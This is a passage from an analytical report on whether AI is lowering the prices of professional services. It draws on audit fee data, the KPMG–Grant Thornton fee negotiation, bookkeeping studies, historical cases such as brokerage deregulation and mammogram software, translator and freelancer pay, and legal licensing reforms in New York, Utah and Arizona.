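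These totals work out at about $2.8 million per company. Ideagen's average for total fees is higher, $3.36 million, presumably because it includes other work that auditors do for the same clients. That average rose 7% in a year, from $3.14 million, and has now risen four years running. Small companies dropping out of the average can't explain the whole rise, because the total paid also went up even though there were fewer companies. Some of the rise may still reflect bigger or more complicated companies, since a fee covers a company's whole audit, however much work that takes.

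An Ideagen survey published in November 2025 found that average audit fees had also risen in every European country it covered but one. In Britain, the Big Four's audit income grew by 9.9% in 2024, after growing by 19.5% in 2023, according to the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW.

Partners have done well over the same period, though not necessarily because of AI. EY (2025) announced that average profit per partner in Britain rose by 9% to £787,000 in the year to June 2025, while revenue from assurance, which includes audits, grew by 3%. Total profit rose by only 4%, so roughly half of the increase per partner came from a fall in the number of partners. *AI Is Taking Over Audit Functions. Accounting Needs to Get Ready* (2026), a Bloomberg Government commentary, reports that KPMG was cutting about 10% of its American audit partners in April 2026 and links the cuts to AI. If the audit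 practice's profit stayed the same, each remaining partner's share would rise by about 11%.

### What earlier AI did to audit fees

The best evidence that AI can lower audit fees predates ChatGPT. *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?* (Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues, 2022) used more than 310,000 CVs to count the AI specialists at the 36 largest American audit firms between 2010 and 2019. An increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much firms differ) in AI hiring over three years predicted fees 0.9% lower after one year, 1.5% after two and 2.1% after three. The two- and three-year estimates pass the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the one-year estimate falls just short.

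The same increase in AI hiring predicted 3.6% fewer accounting staff after three years and 7.1% fewer after four, with the losses concentrated among juniors. If fees fall by 2.1% while staff falls by 3.6%, a firm collects about 1.6% more per employee. That fits the paper's finding that fees per employee rose, and it suggests that firms and clients shared the saving, at least before counting the cost of the AI.

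Clients would have had trouble noticing their share of the gains. On an average audit fee of $2.8 million, a 2.1% reduction is about $59,000, while one year's 7% increase adds about $196,000.

Law and Shen (2024), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, dispute the staffing result. When they reran the earlier analysis, its result looked fragile unless they controlled for both firm size and Big Four membership, which overlap heavily. They also compared 648 American audit offices between 2011 and 2019 and found that offices that hired AI specialists had 4.3% more auditor jobs than those that had not. They found no evidence that AI lowered the total cost of an audit to the client. The audit partners they interviewed attributed this to the high initial cost of AI, the continuing need to comply with audit standards, and rising pay.

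Much of this disagreement depends on where in a firm AI has its effect. Fedyk and colleagues found that audit firms build AI centrally, and that its link to audit quality was much weaker when they measured AI hiring office by office. An office with no AI specialist may still use the firm's tools, so comparing offices could miss much of the effect. The partners Law and Shen interviewed agreed that firms invest centrally but said that local offices mostly decide whether to use the tools. The two papers' findings on fees are closer than they look, since one found a cut of about 2% and the other found none.

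Audit fees also depend on how the client itself uses AI. *Client AI Adoption and Auditing*, which follows American public companies up to 2022, found that companies using AI in their internal processes paid lower audit fees. Companies that put AI into their products had riskier and more complicated accounts, which their auditors examined more closely. Across all the companies that adopted AI, fees did not change systematically. All three studies use data from before generative AI came into wide use.

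### Checking every invoice

Audit firms mostly describe AI as a way to do better audits, not cheaper ones. *EY leverages AI for audit* (Cohn, 2026) reports that EY has been using more AI to make its audits more thorough and turning its auditors into AI developers. Rob Fisher, who runs KPMG's American advisory business, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Efficiency Gains Push Accounting Firms to Reimagine Pricing* (2026) that AI agents let teams examine whole datasets instead of samples. He called it "incredibly important" to price such work by its value.

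More thorough checking can use up the entire saving. Suppose an auditor tests 60 of a company's 100,000 invoices by hand, at ten minutes each, which takes ten hours. An AI system could instead read all 100,000 at almost no cost and flag one in 500 as odd. A person would then have to check 200 invoices, which would take 33 hours at the same pace. The audit would be better but need more than three times the labour. If the system flagged only one in 2,000, the checks would take just over eight hours, so the saving depends on how many invoices the software flags.

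New audit methods do sometimes take less work. Law and Shen cite research in which auditors cut the time spent counting stock from 681 hours to 19 by using drones and automated software.

Better audits are worth having. In the data from the 2010s, having more AI specialists was associated with fewer restatements, which are corrections to accounts that a company has already published. The American audit regulator found that audit quality improved again in 2025 (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*), but Thomson Reuters reported that inspectors for regulators worldwide found slightly more faults. Neither regulatory result isolates the effect of AI.

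Investors get much of the benefit of a better audit, but a company's finance department negotiates the fee and may not notice the improvement. In *Audit Fees Hold Firm, Relationships Are Evolving*, a survey by FERF, the research arm of an association of finance executives, respondents split evenly on whether AI had improved audit quality. Some asked where the savings were going.

### Few bidders

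The largest companies have very few auditors to choose from. *Who Audits Public Companies?* (2026) reports that the Big Four audited about 90% of the largest class of American filers in early 2026. In May they audited 97 of the 100 biggest companies on the London market, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Four Firms Dominate UK Audit Market, Smaller Firms Gain Work* (2026). Independence rules narrow the choice further, because a firm generally cannot audit a company for which it does certain kinds of consulting. All 29 companies in the FTSE 350 index of large British companies that changed auditor in 2024 moved to another Big Four firm, according to AB magazine.

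Changing auditors is also expensive, because the new team has to learn the business and the company's staff have to teach them. Suppose an audit costs any firm $2.5 million to carry out, and switching would cost the company another $300,000. The current auditor can then charge up to $2.8 million before the company would save money by leaving. The table shows what happens if AI saves $500,000 of the work.

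| What happens | Rivals' lowest bid | Current auditor's fee | Its profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $2.5m | $2.8m | $0.3m |
| Every firm saves, and the company asks for bids | $2.0m | $2.3m | $0.3m |
| Every firm saves, but the company doesn't ask | – | $2.8m | $0.8m |
| Only the current auditor saves | $2.5m | $2.8m | $0.8m |
| Every firm spends the saving on extra testing | $2.5m | $2.8m | $0.3m |

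The cost of switching alone doesn't keep the company from getting the saving. It holds the fee $300,000 above rival firms' bids, so when those bids fall by $500,000, the fee does too. The company doesn't get the saving when no rival bids or when the rivals' costs haven't fallen.

Many companies rarely ask for lower fees. In the FERF survey, which had 95 responses, 51% had kept the same auditor for more than ten years and 67% were not considering a change. At least one respondent that held a formal competition cut its fee by 25–30% and stayed with its existing auditor. The threat of leaving produced a larger cut than any estimate of AI's effect on audit fees.

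Smaller firms may not want to bid for large audits. Grant Thornton, then Britain's fifth-largest accountancy firm, stopped competing for FTSE 350 audits in 2018 after too often coming a "glorious second place", in its chief executive's words. Each bid cost about £300,000, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley. At that rate, a firm that won one bid in five would spend £1.5 million for every audit it gained. British rules require FTSE 350 companies to invite bids every ten years and change auditor every twenty, but this has mostly increased competition within the Big Four. AB magazine reports that the government has since shelved a wider reform of the audit market.

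### KPMG bargains with its own auditor

In the best-documented attempt to claim a share of AI savings, KPMG International pressed its auditor, Grant Thornton, to pass them on. KPMG International is the British-based umbrella organisation that coordinates KPMG's national firms. Michaela Peisger, a long-time audit partner from KPMG's German firm, became KPMG International's chief financial officer early in 2025 and led the talks on the audit fee. *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings*, a Financial Times story carried by the Irish Times, cites people familiar with the matter.

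KPMG told Grant Thornton to pass on its savings from AI and threatened to find another auditor unless it agreed to a significant fee cut. KPMG also argued that its books were not especially complicated and that, after several years, Grant Thornton knew the business well enough to work faster. Public filings show that the fee fell from $416,000 for 2024 to $357,000 for 2025, a drop of 14% in dollars, though KPMG would have paid in sterling.

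Neither firm would discuss the negotiation. Grant Thornton said that good audits depend heavily on human judgement, so its fees reflect the cost of both its people and their technology, and that pricing may change as those costs do. KPMG said that AI can create efficiencies but is expensive to develop and run, and that its most powerful effect on audits will be on their quality. Firms that sell audits usually make this argument, but KPMG's finance chief had not treated it as decisive when KPMG was buying an audit.

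The case shows that an auditor will lower its fee under pressure, but few companies can apply that pressure so well. Most buyers can't tell how many hours an audit needs, but Peisger had spent years running audits and could judge which parts AI had made quicker. A simple organisation paying $357,000 can also turn to many mid-sized firms, while the median company in the S&P 500 index of large American companies paid $7.96 million in 2024, according to FERF, and usually chooses among the Big Four. KPMG also had arguments besides AI, so some of the 14% cut, which saved it $59,000, may have nothing to do with AI.

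In a 2026 survey of leaders at large American and British professional firms by the training company General Assembly, 35% of accounting firms said clients were questioning their prices because of AI (Accounting Today, *AI driving firms, clients to revisit pricing models*). PwC's head of AI has said the firm could share some of the benefit with clients where appropriate, while the head of its Australian audit business has said that AI is expensive, so services are not getting cheaper.

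### Tax work and the $170 hour

Tax advisers face the same question with less regulation to protect them. Sergio de la Fe, a partner at the accounting firm RSM US, told Bloomberg Government that a report that takes a tax team 20 hours might take 10 with generative AI, including the time to check it. He asked whether the firm should keep the whole saving as margin or give it all to the client as a lower price. He expected RSM to cut prices in some areas and not in others. RSM plans to spend $1 billion on AI over three years and will want to recover that money.

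The median hourly rate at smaller firms rose by nearly 7% in two years to $170, according to a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 firms by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, cited by Bloomberg Government. That is about 3.4% a year, roughly in line with consumer price inflation and less than half the pace at large American law firms.

For a client who pays by the hour, a large fall in hours matters much more than a modest rise in the rate. Twenty hours at about $159, the rate two years earlier, would have cost $3,180, while ten hours at $170 cost $1,700, or 47% less. The institute's report recommends that firms consider moving away from hourly billing faster, which would protect them from this loss of revenue. Many tax clients already pay a fixed fee per return, so the hourly rate is a poor guide to what they pay.

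Companies that automate tax returns could undercut these firms, but some have chosen to buy them instead. Accounting Today's *What AI will do for you in 2026* quotes a practitioner who had seen a "tremendous uptick" in Instagram ads urging owners of small tax practices to sell to technology companies that plan to automate the work entirely. A company that buys a practice gets clients who are used to its fees, and earns more if those fees don't fall. It has a reason to cut them only if lower prices would attract many new clients or if existing clients start to leave. Large accounting firms still rarely sell AI directly to clients. In the General Assembly survey, 10% said they were moving from billable hours towards AI products that clients pay to use.

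### Bookkeeping with AI

Bookkeeping should be where prices fall first, and it has the most detailed evidence of how accountants use generative AI. *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) surveyed 277 accountants and examined hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized companies, in partnership with a firm that sells AI accounting software. Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week than those who did not. They also finished each month's accounts in about 14 days instead of 21.6, and sorted transactions into 12% more categories, which makes the accounts more detailed.

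If the 55% came entirely from time saved, each client would take 35% less work, but other results in the study make that unlikely. AI users spent 8.5 percentage points less of their week on data entry, about three and a half hours, which would make room for only about 9% more work of the same kind. They did not serve significantly more separate clients overall (CFO Brew, 2025), so many of the extra contacts may have been with the same clients. The accountants also chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have been busier or better organised to begin with. A small pilot experiment avoided that problem by assigning AI help at random, and the participants who got it were faster and more accurate.

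*Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a blog post that quotes the paper at length, reports that AI users used saved time to talk more with clients and check quality, and that they logged more billable hours. Clients who pay by the hour could therefore get higher bills.

Some of the extra checking is necessary. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that 62% of the accountants surveyed worried about errors. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, experienced accountants tended to step in when the software indicated low confidence, while junior staff more often accepted its answer anyway and gained less from using it. A firm that saved money by leaving the books to its juniors would therefore risk more mistakes. The surveys date from November 2024 and March 2025, and newer software probably needs less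 correction.

The study did not measure fees, but the time savings it found would probably support only a small price cut. A bookkeeper who charges $500 a month and saves 8.5% of her time could charge about $43 less and earn the same per hour. If her rate then rose by 7% over two years, as the median accounting firm's did, the increase would cancel three quarters of that cut.

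## Did earlier technologies lower prices, and what has happened in unlicensed work?

If regulation and payment rules keep professional prices up, technology should lower prices most where those rules are weakest. Earlier technologies and generative AI's effect on work that needs no licence both offer tests of this.

### Mammogram software

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a scan for a radiologist to check. American regulators approved it for mammograms in 1998, but adoption stayed below 5% until Medicare agreed to pay more for mammograms read with it, according to *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* reports that radiologists used it on 74% of mammograms by 2008.

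Medicare got little for the extra money it paid for computer-aided mammogram reading. Fenton and colleagues studied community clinics' results from 1998 to 2002 and found that radiologists were less accurate overall when they used the software. A 2011 study found that radiologists using it called more healthy women back for tests without catching a larger share of cancers. Another study, covering 271 radiologists and 323,973 women between 2003 and 2009, found no gain in accuracy.

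Some smaller studies were more favourable. In one described in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, radiologists found 19.5% more cancers after their clinic introduced CAD, while the share of women they called back rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. The radiologists also had to review every mark the software made, and they rejected 97.4% of them.

The software had a better chance of saving money in countries such as Britain, where two radiologists read every mammogram. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* cites a review in which one reader with CAD caught as many cancers as two readers without it, although other studies found that CAD cost more than a second reader. American clinics generally used one reader, so there was no second salary to save. The Swedish screening trial also took place in a system that uses two readers, so an American clinic could not expect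 the same saving from AI.

### Electronic health records

Electronic records let doctors fill in long notes quickly, and insurers worried about the effect on bills years before AI scribes. *The Effect of Adoption of an Electronic Health Record on Duplicate Testing* cites a 2012 government report that found that use of the two highest billing codes for office visits rose by 17% between 2001 and 2010, and use of the top code for emergency visits rose by 21%. Some Medicare contractors warned doctors that they would not pay for care documented with copied text.

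Medicare payments rose by 47% at hospitals that received federal incentives to adopt electronic records, compared with 32% at hospitals that had not adopted them. If both groups started with equal payments, the adopters' payments ended about 11% higher. But hospitals chose whether to adopt, and those that were growing or treating sicker patients may have adopted first.

Payment rules changed at the same time. In January 2011, Medicare raised the number of secondary diagnoses a hospital could list on a claim from 9 to 24, as *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity* explains. The incentives for electronic records began that year. Patients could therefore look sicker on paper because of the software, the extra space or both. By 2016 more than 95% of eligible hospitals had met the government's criteria for using electronic records,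 which left few others to compare them with.

Neither electronic records nor mammogram software lowered the prices Medicare paid. *Improved efficiency of coding systems with health information technology* describes the earlier research on records and coding as mixed, so the evidence that electronic records raised bills is weaker than the evidence on mammogram software, for which Medicare explicitly paid extra.

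### Share trading after 1975

For 183 years, American stockbrokers charged fixed commissions, and the exchange could expel a broker who charged less. Brokers regularly took 2% or more of a typical trade, according to the financial journalist Zweig in *The Day Wall Street Changed Forever*. Computers could have lowered the cost of trading, but the fixed commissions kept brokers from passing the savings on to customers.

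In 1968 the president of the New York Stock Exchange warned that freely set commissions would weaken the safeguards protecting investors, much as defenders of licensing argue today. When the exchange asked for higher commissions in 1973, the Securities and Exchange Commission agreed on condition that fixed rates end on 1 May 1975 (Zweig, 2015). The table shows the price of a small trade over time, using figures from Fortune (2019). It assumes $200 for the old commission, which Fortune gives only as "a few hundred bucks".

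| Period | Commission | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rates, before May 1975 | $200 | – |
| Discount brokers, after May 1975 | $70 | −65% |
| Online brokers, 1990s | $14.95 | −79% |
| Online brokers, before October 2019 | $4.95 | −67% |
| Large online brokers, October 2019 | $0 | −100% |

Online trading cannot explain the first fall, because it did not yet exist. The broker Charles Schwab's *The action that forever altered investing* describes how the firm cut its fees by more than half after the rule change. Schwab also reduced its services, according to Financial History (2025), so part of the lower price reflected customers getting less. Merrill Lynch, then a much bigger firm, announced that it would raise its commissions. Ending fixed rates let cheaper rivals compete but did not make established firms cut their prices.

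Technology contributed more to the later falls. American consumer prices roughly tripled between 1975 and the late 1990s, so an online trade at $14.95 cost over 90% less, after inflation, than a $70 trade in 1975. Competition still mattered, since two of Schwab's rivals dropped their commissions within a day of its move to zero in 2019. Trading did not become entirely free, because brokers earn interest on customers' cash and often receive payments from the firms that execute their orders.

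American lawyers lost their own fixed prices in 1975, when the Supreme Court ruled that a bar association's minimum fee schedule broke competition law. Since then they have been free to undercut each other, but the rules on who may practise law have remained, so a legal equivalent of Schwab would have to be a law firm owned by lawyers.

### House sales and tax returns

In England and Wales, solicitors long had a monopoly on conveyancing, the legal work of transferring property from seller to buyer. Parliament ended the monopoly by creating a new profession of licensed conveyancers, who began trading in 1987. Conveyancing fees fell by 45% between 1986 and 1993, after adjusting for inflation.

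The new competitors were only one cause. The number of home sales halved between 1988 and 1992, so solicitors were competing for much less work, and word processors were making standard documents quicker to produce. *Competition in Conveyancing* (Domberger and Sherr, 1987) examined how the structure of fees was already changing between 1983 and 1985, before any licensed conveyancer had opened. Solicitors expected the new competition and had recently gained the right to advertise.

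Differences between towns help to separate the effect of the rules from that of the technology, because word processors were on sale everywhere. Across 27 local markets, the way solicitors responded to advertising and to licensed conveyancers had a significant effect on how much their prices varied between customers. This suggests that competition was one cause of the change in pricing, but it doesn't show how much of the 45% competition explains.

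Opening the market did not make clients well informed. The Legal Services Board's *Prices of Individual Consumer Legal Services 2024* (2024) says its first survey, in 2015, found wide variation in prices for common legal services, with lower prices at firms that published them online. The competition regulator later cited that survey as evidence of limited competition. Prices still respond to demand. Today's Conveyancer reports that average fees on one comparison site fell by 0.5% in 2025, and attributes the fall to firms competing for work in a quiet market, not to AI.

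Tax software lowered costs in a different way. Americans are allowed to prepare their own tax returns, so software companies can sell directly to taxpayers instead of to accountants. Suppose 100 people each pay a preparer $200, and 40 of them switch to a $50 program. The average cost of filing falls from $200 to $140, although the preparer has not cut her fee. Statistics on professional fees would not show this saving, and her average fee may even rise if the people who switch have the simplest returns.

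### Translators' pay

Almost anyone may sell translations, and technology has put pressure on translators' pay for decades. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) describes how agencies used software that stores past translations to pay less for sentences resembling old ones. Machine translation has extended this practice to whole documents through post-editing, in which a person corrects the machine's translation.

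In *Lost in compensation* (2025), Girletti and Lefer surveyed 370 freelance translators in Belgium and Switzerland between June 2024 and January 2025. Belgian agencies paid an average of €0.10 a word for translation and €0.06 for post-editing (correcting machine translations), about 40% less. At those rates, a translator has to post-edit 67% more words an hour than she would translate to earn the same amount. Agencies usually discounted both rates further for repeated text.

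In Switzerland, freelancers who post-edited (corrected machine translations) for clients directly mostly charged by the hour, at an average of about 94 francs, compared with about 90 francs for revising a human translation. With hourly billing, a client pays less when the work takes less time, and the translator's hourly pay does not fall. Belgian translators, who mostly did their post-editing for agencies, had less say over how they were paid.

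Rates have fallen further in some kinds of work. A subtitler told the Financial Times (*How AI has de-skilled translation*) that one agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it moved to post-editing. He would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same. This is only one person's account, but the cut is much larger than the Belgian average.

ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025) suggests that many agencies passed such savings on to clients. Prices began falling in 2023 and the trend strengthened in 2024, while the companies' gross margin on translation (the share of the price left after direct costs such as translators' pay) held at 38%. If an agency keeps that margin and pays the translator €0.06 a word instead of €0.10, the client's price falls from about €0.16 to just under €0.10. The survey relies on what respondents report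 and mostly covers small companies, so it cannot show what the largest agencies did.

Girletti and Lefer cite a more encouraging 2024 survey of 600 language professionals, mostly freelancers, in which about 70% said their rates had risen or stayed the same. But an unchanged rate buys less after several years of inflation, and a translator can keep her rate while losing clients.

Quebec reserves the title of certified translator but lets people without it translate. In late 2025, Bowker and Rodrigues surveyed members of the province's professional body for translators for *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (2026). About 92% of those who gave their status held the title, yet many reported losing work to AI, and 29% were thinking of leaving the profession because of it. The title seems to offer limited protection when clients can hire translators without it, which is consistent with the small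 pay premium that American researchers found for certification without licensing.

### Freelance writing and design

Online marketplaces show changes in demand quickly because clients post new jobs every day. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarizes a study in which postings for easily automated writing and coding fell by 21% relative to manual work, and postings for image creation fell by 17%. Both declines came within months of the release of ChatGPT and the first popular image generators, which were far weaker than today's tools.

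Early price changes were smaller. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that, after ChatGPT came out, freelancers in writing occupations exposed to AI got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less. This implies that they earned about 3% less per job, because of lower prices or smaller jobs. The review also describes a study in which freelance translators completed fewer tasks and earned less, while web developers completed more and earned more. So AI can increase demand enough to raise workers' earnings even in unlicensed occupations.

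*From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites research in which experienced, top-rated freelancers fared no better than others, with some signs that they fared worse. Elite law firms, by contrast, have so far raised their rates faster than anyone else.

The newest marketplace figures suggest that many clients now do the writing themselves. Chin and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Upwork, found that postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as postings overall between early 2023 and early 2025. Content writing made up 14.5% of the ChatGPT conversations they sampled but 1.3% of Upwork postings. Clients who switch from a writer to a chatbot may save nearly the whole fee, but as with tax software, the saving does not appear in the prices writers charge.

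On Upwork, hourly rates on postings for work involving AI were about 1.5% higher than on comparable postings, but freelancers worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days after being hired. The much larger budgets on fixed-price AI projects therefore probably reflect bigger projects.

Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in mid-2025 for *Using the Tool That Replaces You*. One designer said their community had an unwritten rule against making a logo for less than $5, but by the time of the interview people were charging $1–3, a cut of 40–80%. The designer first blamed inexperienced newcomers who underbid, then template websites and AI, so AI was only part of the cause.

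Another freelancer said clients who offered her less told her, "I can do this with AI, too." Clients could bargain down the price without using AI or even being right about how well it worked. A company facing a lawsuit cannot make that threat so easily, because in most courts it must appear through a lawyer. Hasan stresses that only three of the 30 interviewees described price pressure directly, so the interviews cannot show how common it is.

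### When mistakes are cheap

The fall in translators' rates fits the idea that savings reach clients more easily where anyone may compete. But licensing is not the only difference between legal work and writing product descriptions. A client can usually spot a bad description and ask for another. Suppose AI gets 5% of descriptions wrong and each bad one costs $20 to replace. The expected loss is $1 per description, so paying someone $5 to check each one would be a waste. In the earlier legal example, the same error rate made a four-hour review worth paying for, and it would still be worth paying for if lawyers did not need licences.

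A cheaper product may also be a worse one. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that post-editing can take more work than translating from scratch and that many in the industry think the result is worse. If a post-edited translation is 40% cheaper but worse, the price of a translation of the old quality has fallen by less than 40%, if at all. The same applies to a $2 logo made from a template.

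Competition between countries is another complication. Swiss translators complained of foreign freelancers who charge much less, and the Bangladeshi designers sell to clients all over the world. Lawyers, doctors and auditors face little foreign competition, partly because of licensing and partly because their work depends on local law or on meeting the patient.

Unlicensed work in which mistakes have serious consequences would make a better comparison. Translating contracts and medical documents comes close. These were the most common specialities among Girletti and Lefer's respondents in both countries, but the survey's average rates combine all subjects. If rates for medical translation had held up while rates for general text fell, the consequences of mistakes would explain more of the difference between the professions and freelance work, and licensing would explain less.

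## Can clients use AI without a licensed professional?

Even if professionals don't lower their fees, clients can spend less by doing the work themselves with AI or buying it from a new kind of firm that charges less. Established firms cannot prevent this by keeping prices high, because high fees make the alternatives more attractive.

American licensing laws mostly restrict what people may do for others. People may write their own wills, prepare their own tax returns, defend themselves in court or ask a chatbot about a rash. A licence is necessary when someone advises on another person's case, or when a court, a pharmacist or an investor requires a professional's name on the work.

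| Client's need | What the client can do with AI | What still takes a licence |
|---|---|---|
| A simple will or tax return | All of it | Nothing |
| Defence against a lawsuit | Research, drafting and, for an individual, speaking in court | Appearing for a company, in most courts |
| Treatment for an illness | Finding out what it might be | Most prescriptions, and surgery |
| Annual accounts | Bookkeeping and preparing the figures | The audit opinion |

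The audit is the hardest of these to replace, because investors value the opinion for coming from someone outside the company.

### Work that companies take back

In-house lawyers are licensed themselves, so a company can move work to them without breaking licensing rules. Many in-house lawyers in the Juro survey expect AI to help them take on this work.

Suppose a law firm charges $400 an hour, or $4,000 for a ten-hour matter. A company's in-house lawyer costs $150 an hour but knows the field less well and would need 30 hours, or $4,500, so the company hires the firm. If AI cuts her time to 15 hours, she can do the matter for $2,250, and the firm has to charge less than that to keep the work. If AI also cuts the firm's time to five hours, the firm can charge $2,000 at its old rate and keep the work. If it doubles its rate, it will charge $4,000 again and lose the work, even if no other law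 firm has cut its prices.

This limits fees only for work that a company's own lawyers can do. It doesn't help a business too small to employ a lawyer, and few companies would handle their riskiest lawsuits themselves. Large American firms were still billing more hours in early 2026 than a year before, so companies had either brought little work in-house by then or found new work to send out.

### Legal advice from someone who isn't a lawyer

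People without a lawyer on staff depend on the legal help that others are allowed to sell or give them. LegalZoom, which prepares standard documents such as trademark filings, has faced lawsuits over its services for years, and Curl and colleagues describe four disputes. Customers in Missouri sued in 2011, arguing that the company was practising law because it promised to take over once they had answered a few questions online. LegalZoom paid them compensation and changed its business. It accepted conditions from the North Carolina State Bar in 2015, then faced a suit by California trademark lawyers in 2017 and a class action in New Jersey in 2024. The rules raised the company's costs and limited what it could offer, but it stayed in the market.

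Upsolve, a New York nonprofit, planned to train volunteers to give free advice to people sued over a debt. In New York, these people can respond with a one-page form that lists common defences, but some of the defences, such as faulty delivery of the court papers, need explaining. The volunteers would follow a 12-page guide to help people fill in the form, and would tell clients that they were not lawyers. New York's rules forbid this because the volunteers would be advising particular people.

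Upsolve sued in 2022, claiming a free-speech right to give the advice, and a federal judge let the program go ahead while the case continued. An appeal court reversed that order in September 2025 because the judge had applied too strict a test to the state's rules. Judge Kaplan, who had taken over the case, dismissed it in March 2026. He read the precedents as requiring New York to show that its rules suit the general problem of incompetent advice, but not that Upsolve's advice would hurt anyone (Kaplan, 2026, *Memorandum Opinion Granting Motion to Dismiss and Order*).

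The Institute for Justice (2026), which represents Upsolve, objects that under this ruling no evidence could show that such a law goes too far. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined later that month to review the appeal court's decision. Judge Kaplan's dismissal is now before the appeal court, according to the Manhattan Institute's *Amicus Brief*, which supports Upsolve.

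The case matters for AI because New York distinguishes general legal information from advice to a particular client. Anyone there may publish a book explaining how to fill in legal forms, since a book does not address a particular client. A chatbot can give both general information and individual advice. It can explain a time limit as a book would, but if a user types in her dates and asks which box to tick, the answer concerns her own case. Curl and colleagues report that some scholars think the rules cannot apply to AI because it is not a person exercising legal judgement, while New York's bar association thinks chatbots "hover on the line" of breaking them. All agree that the law is unclear. That uncertainty probably deters a nonprofit with a tool made for debt cases more than it deters someone who asks a general chatbot.

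### Poor advice or none

Participants in Federal Trade Commission discussions in 2009 estimated that 60–95% of people sued over consumer debts lose by default because they never respond. Upsolve's complaint cites estimates that more than 90% have no lawyer. For many of them, a lawyer would cost more than the lawyer could save them.

Suppose a creditor sues for $2,000. A lawyer charges $1,500 and has a 50% chance of defeating the claim, while a defendant using free AI has a 30% chance.

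| Defendant's choice | Fee | Average amount paid to the creditor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not responding | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Using AI | $0 | $1,400 | $1,400 |
| Hiring a lawyer | $1,500 | $1,000 | $2,500 |

Hiring the lawyer is the worst choice for this defendant, even though the lawyer gives better advice. A rule that barred her from using the AI, intended to protect her, would cost her $600 on average because she would go back to not responding.

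Regulators worry about people who cannot judge how often a chatbot makes mistakes. Suppose a father uses a free chatbot to write a will, with a 3% chance of a mistake that costs his family $100,000. The expected loss is $3,000. A lawyer who charges $1,500 and has a 0.5% chance of making such a mistake has an expected total cost of $2,000, so she is the better choice. But the father sees only the prices, and any mistake will come to light after his death. If the chatbot's error rate fell below 2%, it would be cheaper than the lawyer, but he would not know that either.

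Several reforms fall between requiring a full licence and requiring none. Seven states have created a tier of legal providers who have less training than lawyers and do a narrower range of work, and ten more were considering it as of February 2026, according to Curl and colleagues. The economist David Autor compares this to the creation of nurse practitioners, and thinks AI could let such workers take on tasks that used to need more expertise. Evidence on check-ups by nurse practitioners suggests that such reforms might lower prices by a few per cent, or somewhat more if AI widened the range of work these providers could do.

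Joseph Avery and his co-authors would go further and let anyone, including an AI company, sell any legal service except representation in court. Bar associations would control only the title of lawyer, much as Quebec's professional body controls the title of certified translator. Clients could still sue for negligence, but this protects them only if they notice the mistake.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, proposes that the state license competing private regulators and judge them by results such as access to legal help. England and Wales have a partial version, in which the Legal Services Board oversees the bodies that regulate lawyers. In 2024 the board criticised the solicitors' regulator for failings before the collapse of the law firm Axiom Ince, so overseeing regulators does not guarantee that they regulate well.

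### New owners for law firms

In most states, ownership rules prevent companies from selling cheap legal help on a large scale in the way Hadfield proposes. She starts from the Clio figures for a small-practice lawyer's day, in which clients paid for 1.6 hours at an average of $260 an hour. That comes to $416, or $52 for each hour at work, of which the lawyer kept $25–40 after expenses. Hadfield argues that a large company with central billing, marketing and customer service could fill its lawyers' days and sell their time at $30–50 an hour. That would cut the price by more than 80%, and the lawyers might earn no less than before.

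Arizona and Utah have relaxed their rules on who can provide legal services. Arizona dropped its ownership limits and now licenses firms with owners who aren't lawyers, called alternative business structures. Utah set up a "sandbox", in which firms operate under relaxed rules while a regulator watches them. The regulator can waive the ownership limits and also the ban on legal work without a licence. The second waiver matters most for AI because it lets software or people without a licence give legal help. Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* (2025) reports that Arizona went from 19 authorized firms in 2022 to 136 in April 2025, while Utah went from 39 to 11 after its regulators narrowed the entry conditions. Utah's sandbox has not attracted the technology that regulators had hoped for, and it expires in 2027.

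Even at its height, Utah's sandbox tested lawyers working for new employers more than it tested replacements for lawyers. IAALS's *Utah Sandbox Evaluation* found that the share of services provided by lawyers rose from 72% to 79% as the total number of services grew from 612 to more than 76,000. It also found that Utah had approved no firm in its most innovative category.

Clients rarely complained. Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel (2025), in *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox*, counted 14 complaints by January 2024. Nine were about the kinds of harm the regulator monitors, or one for every 8,468 services. Three audits found satisfactory work. But a low number of complaints does not prove good quality when clients cannot judge the work, and Cornett and colleagues call the data on quality "extremely limited". Nobody keeps equivalent records for ordinary law firms.

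The evaluators also have a stake in the idea. IAALS, a research institute at the University of Denver, designed the model on which Utah based its sandbox, and one of the Stanford researchers was the first head of the Utah office that runs it.

LawNext's *Arizona Republic Investigation Finds Consumer Harm, Loopholes and Conflicts of Interest* (2026) describes the newspaper's findings about licensed firms in Arizona. Clients or prosecutors had accused more than a dozen licensed firms of harming clients or breaking consumer protection law, in some cases through illegal automated calls. At least half of the firms did business in other states, and some worked more like call centres that passed cases on. Several members of the committee that advises on licences also earned money by counselling applicants.

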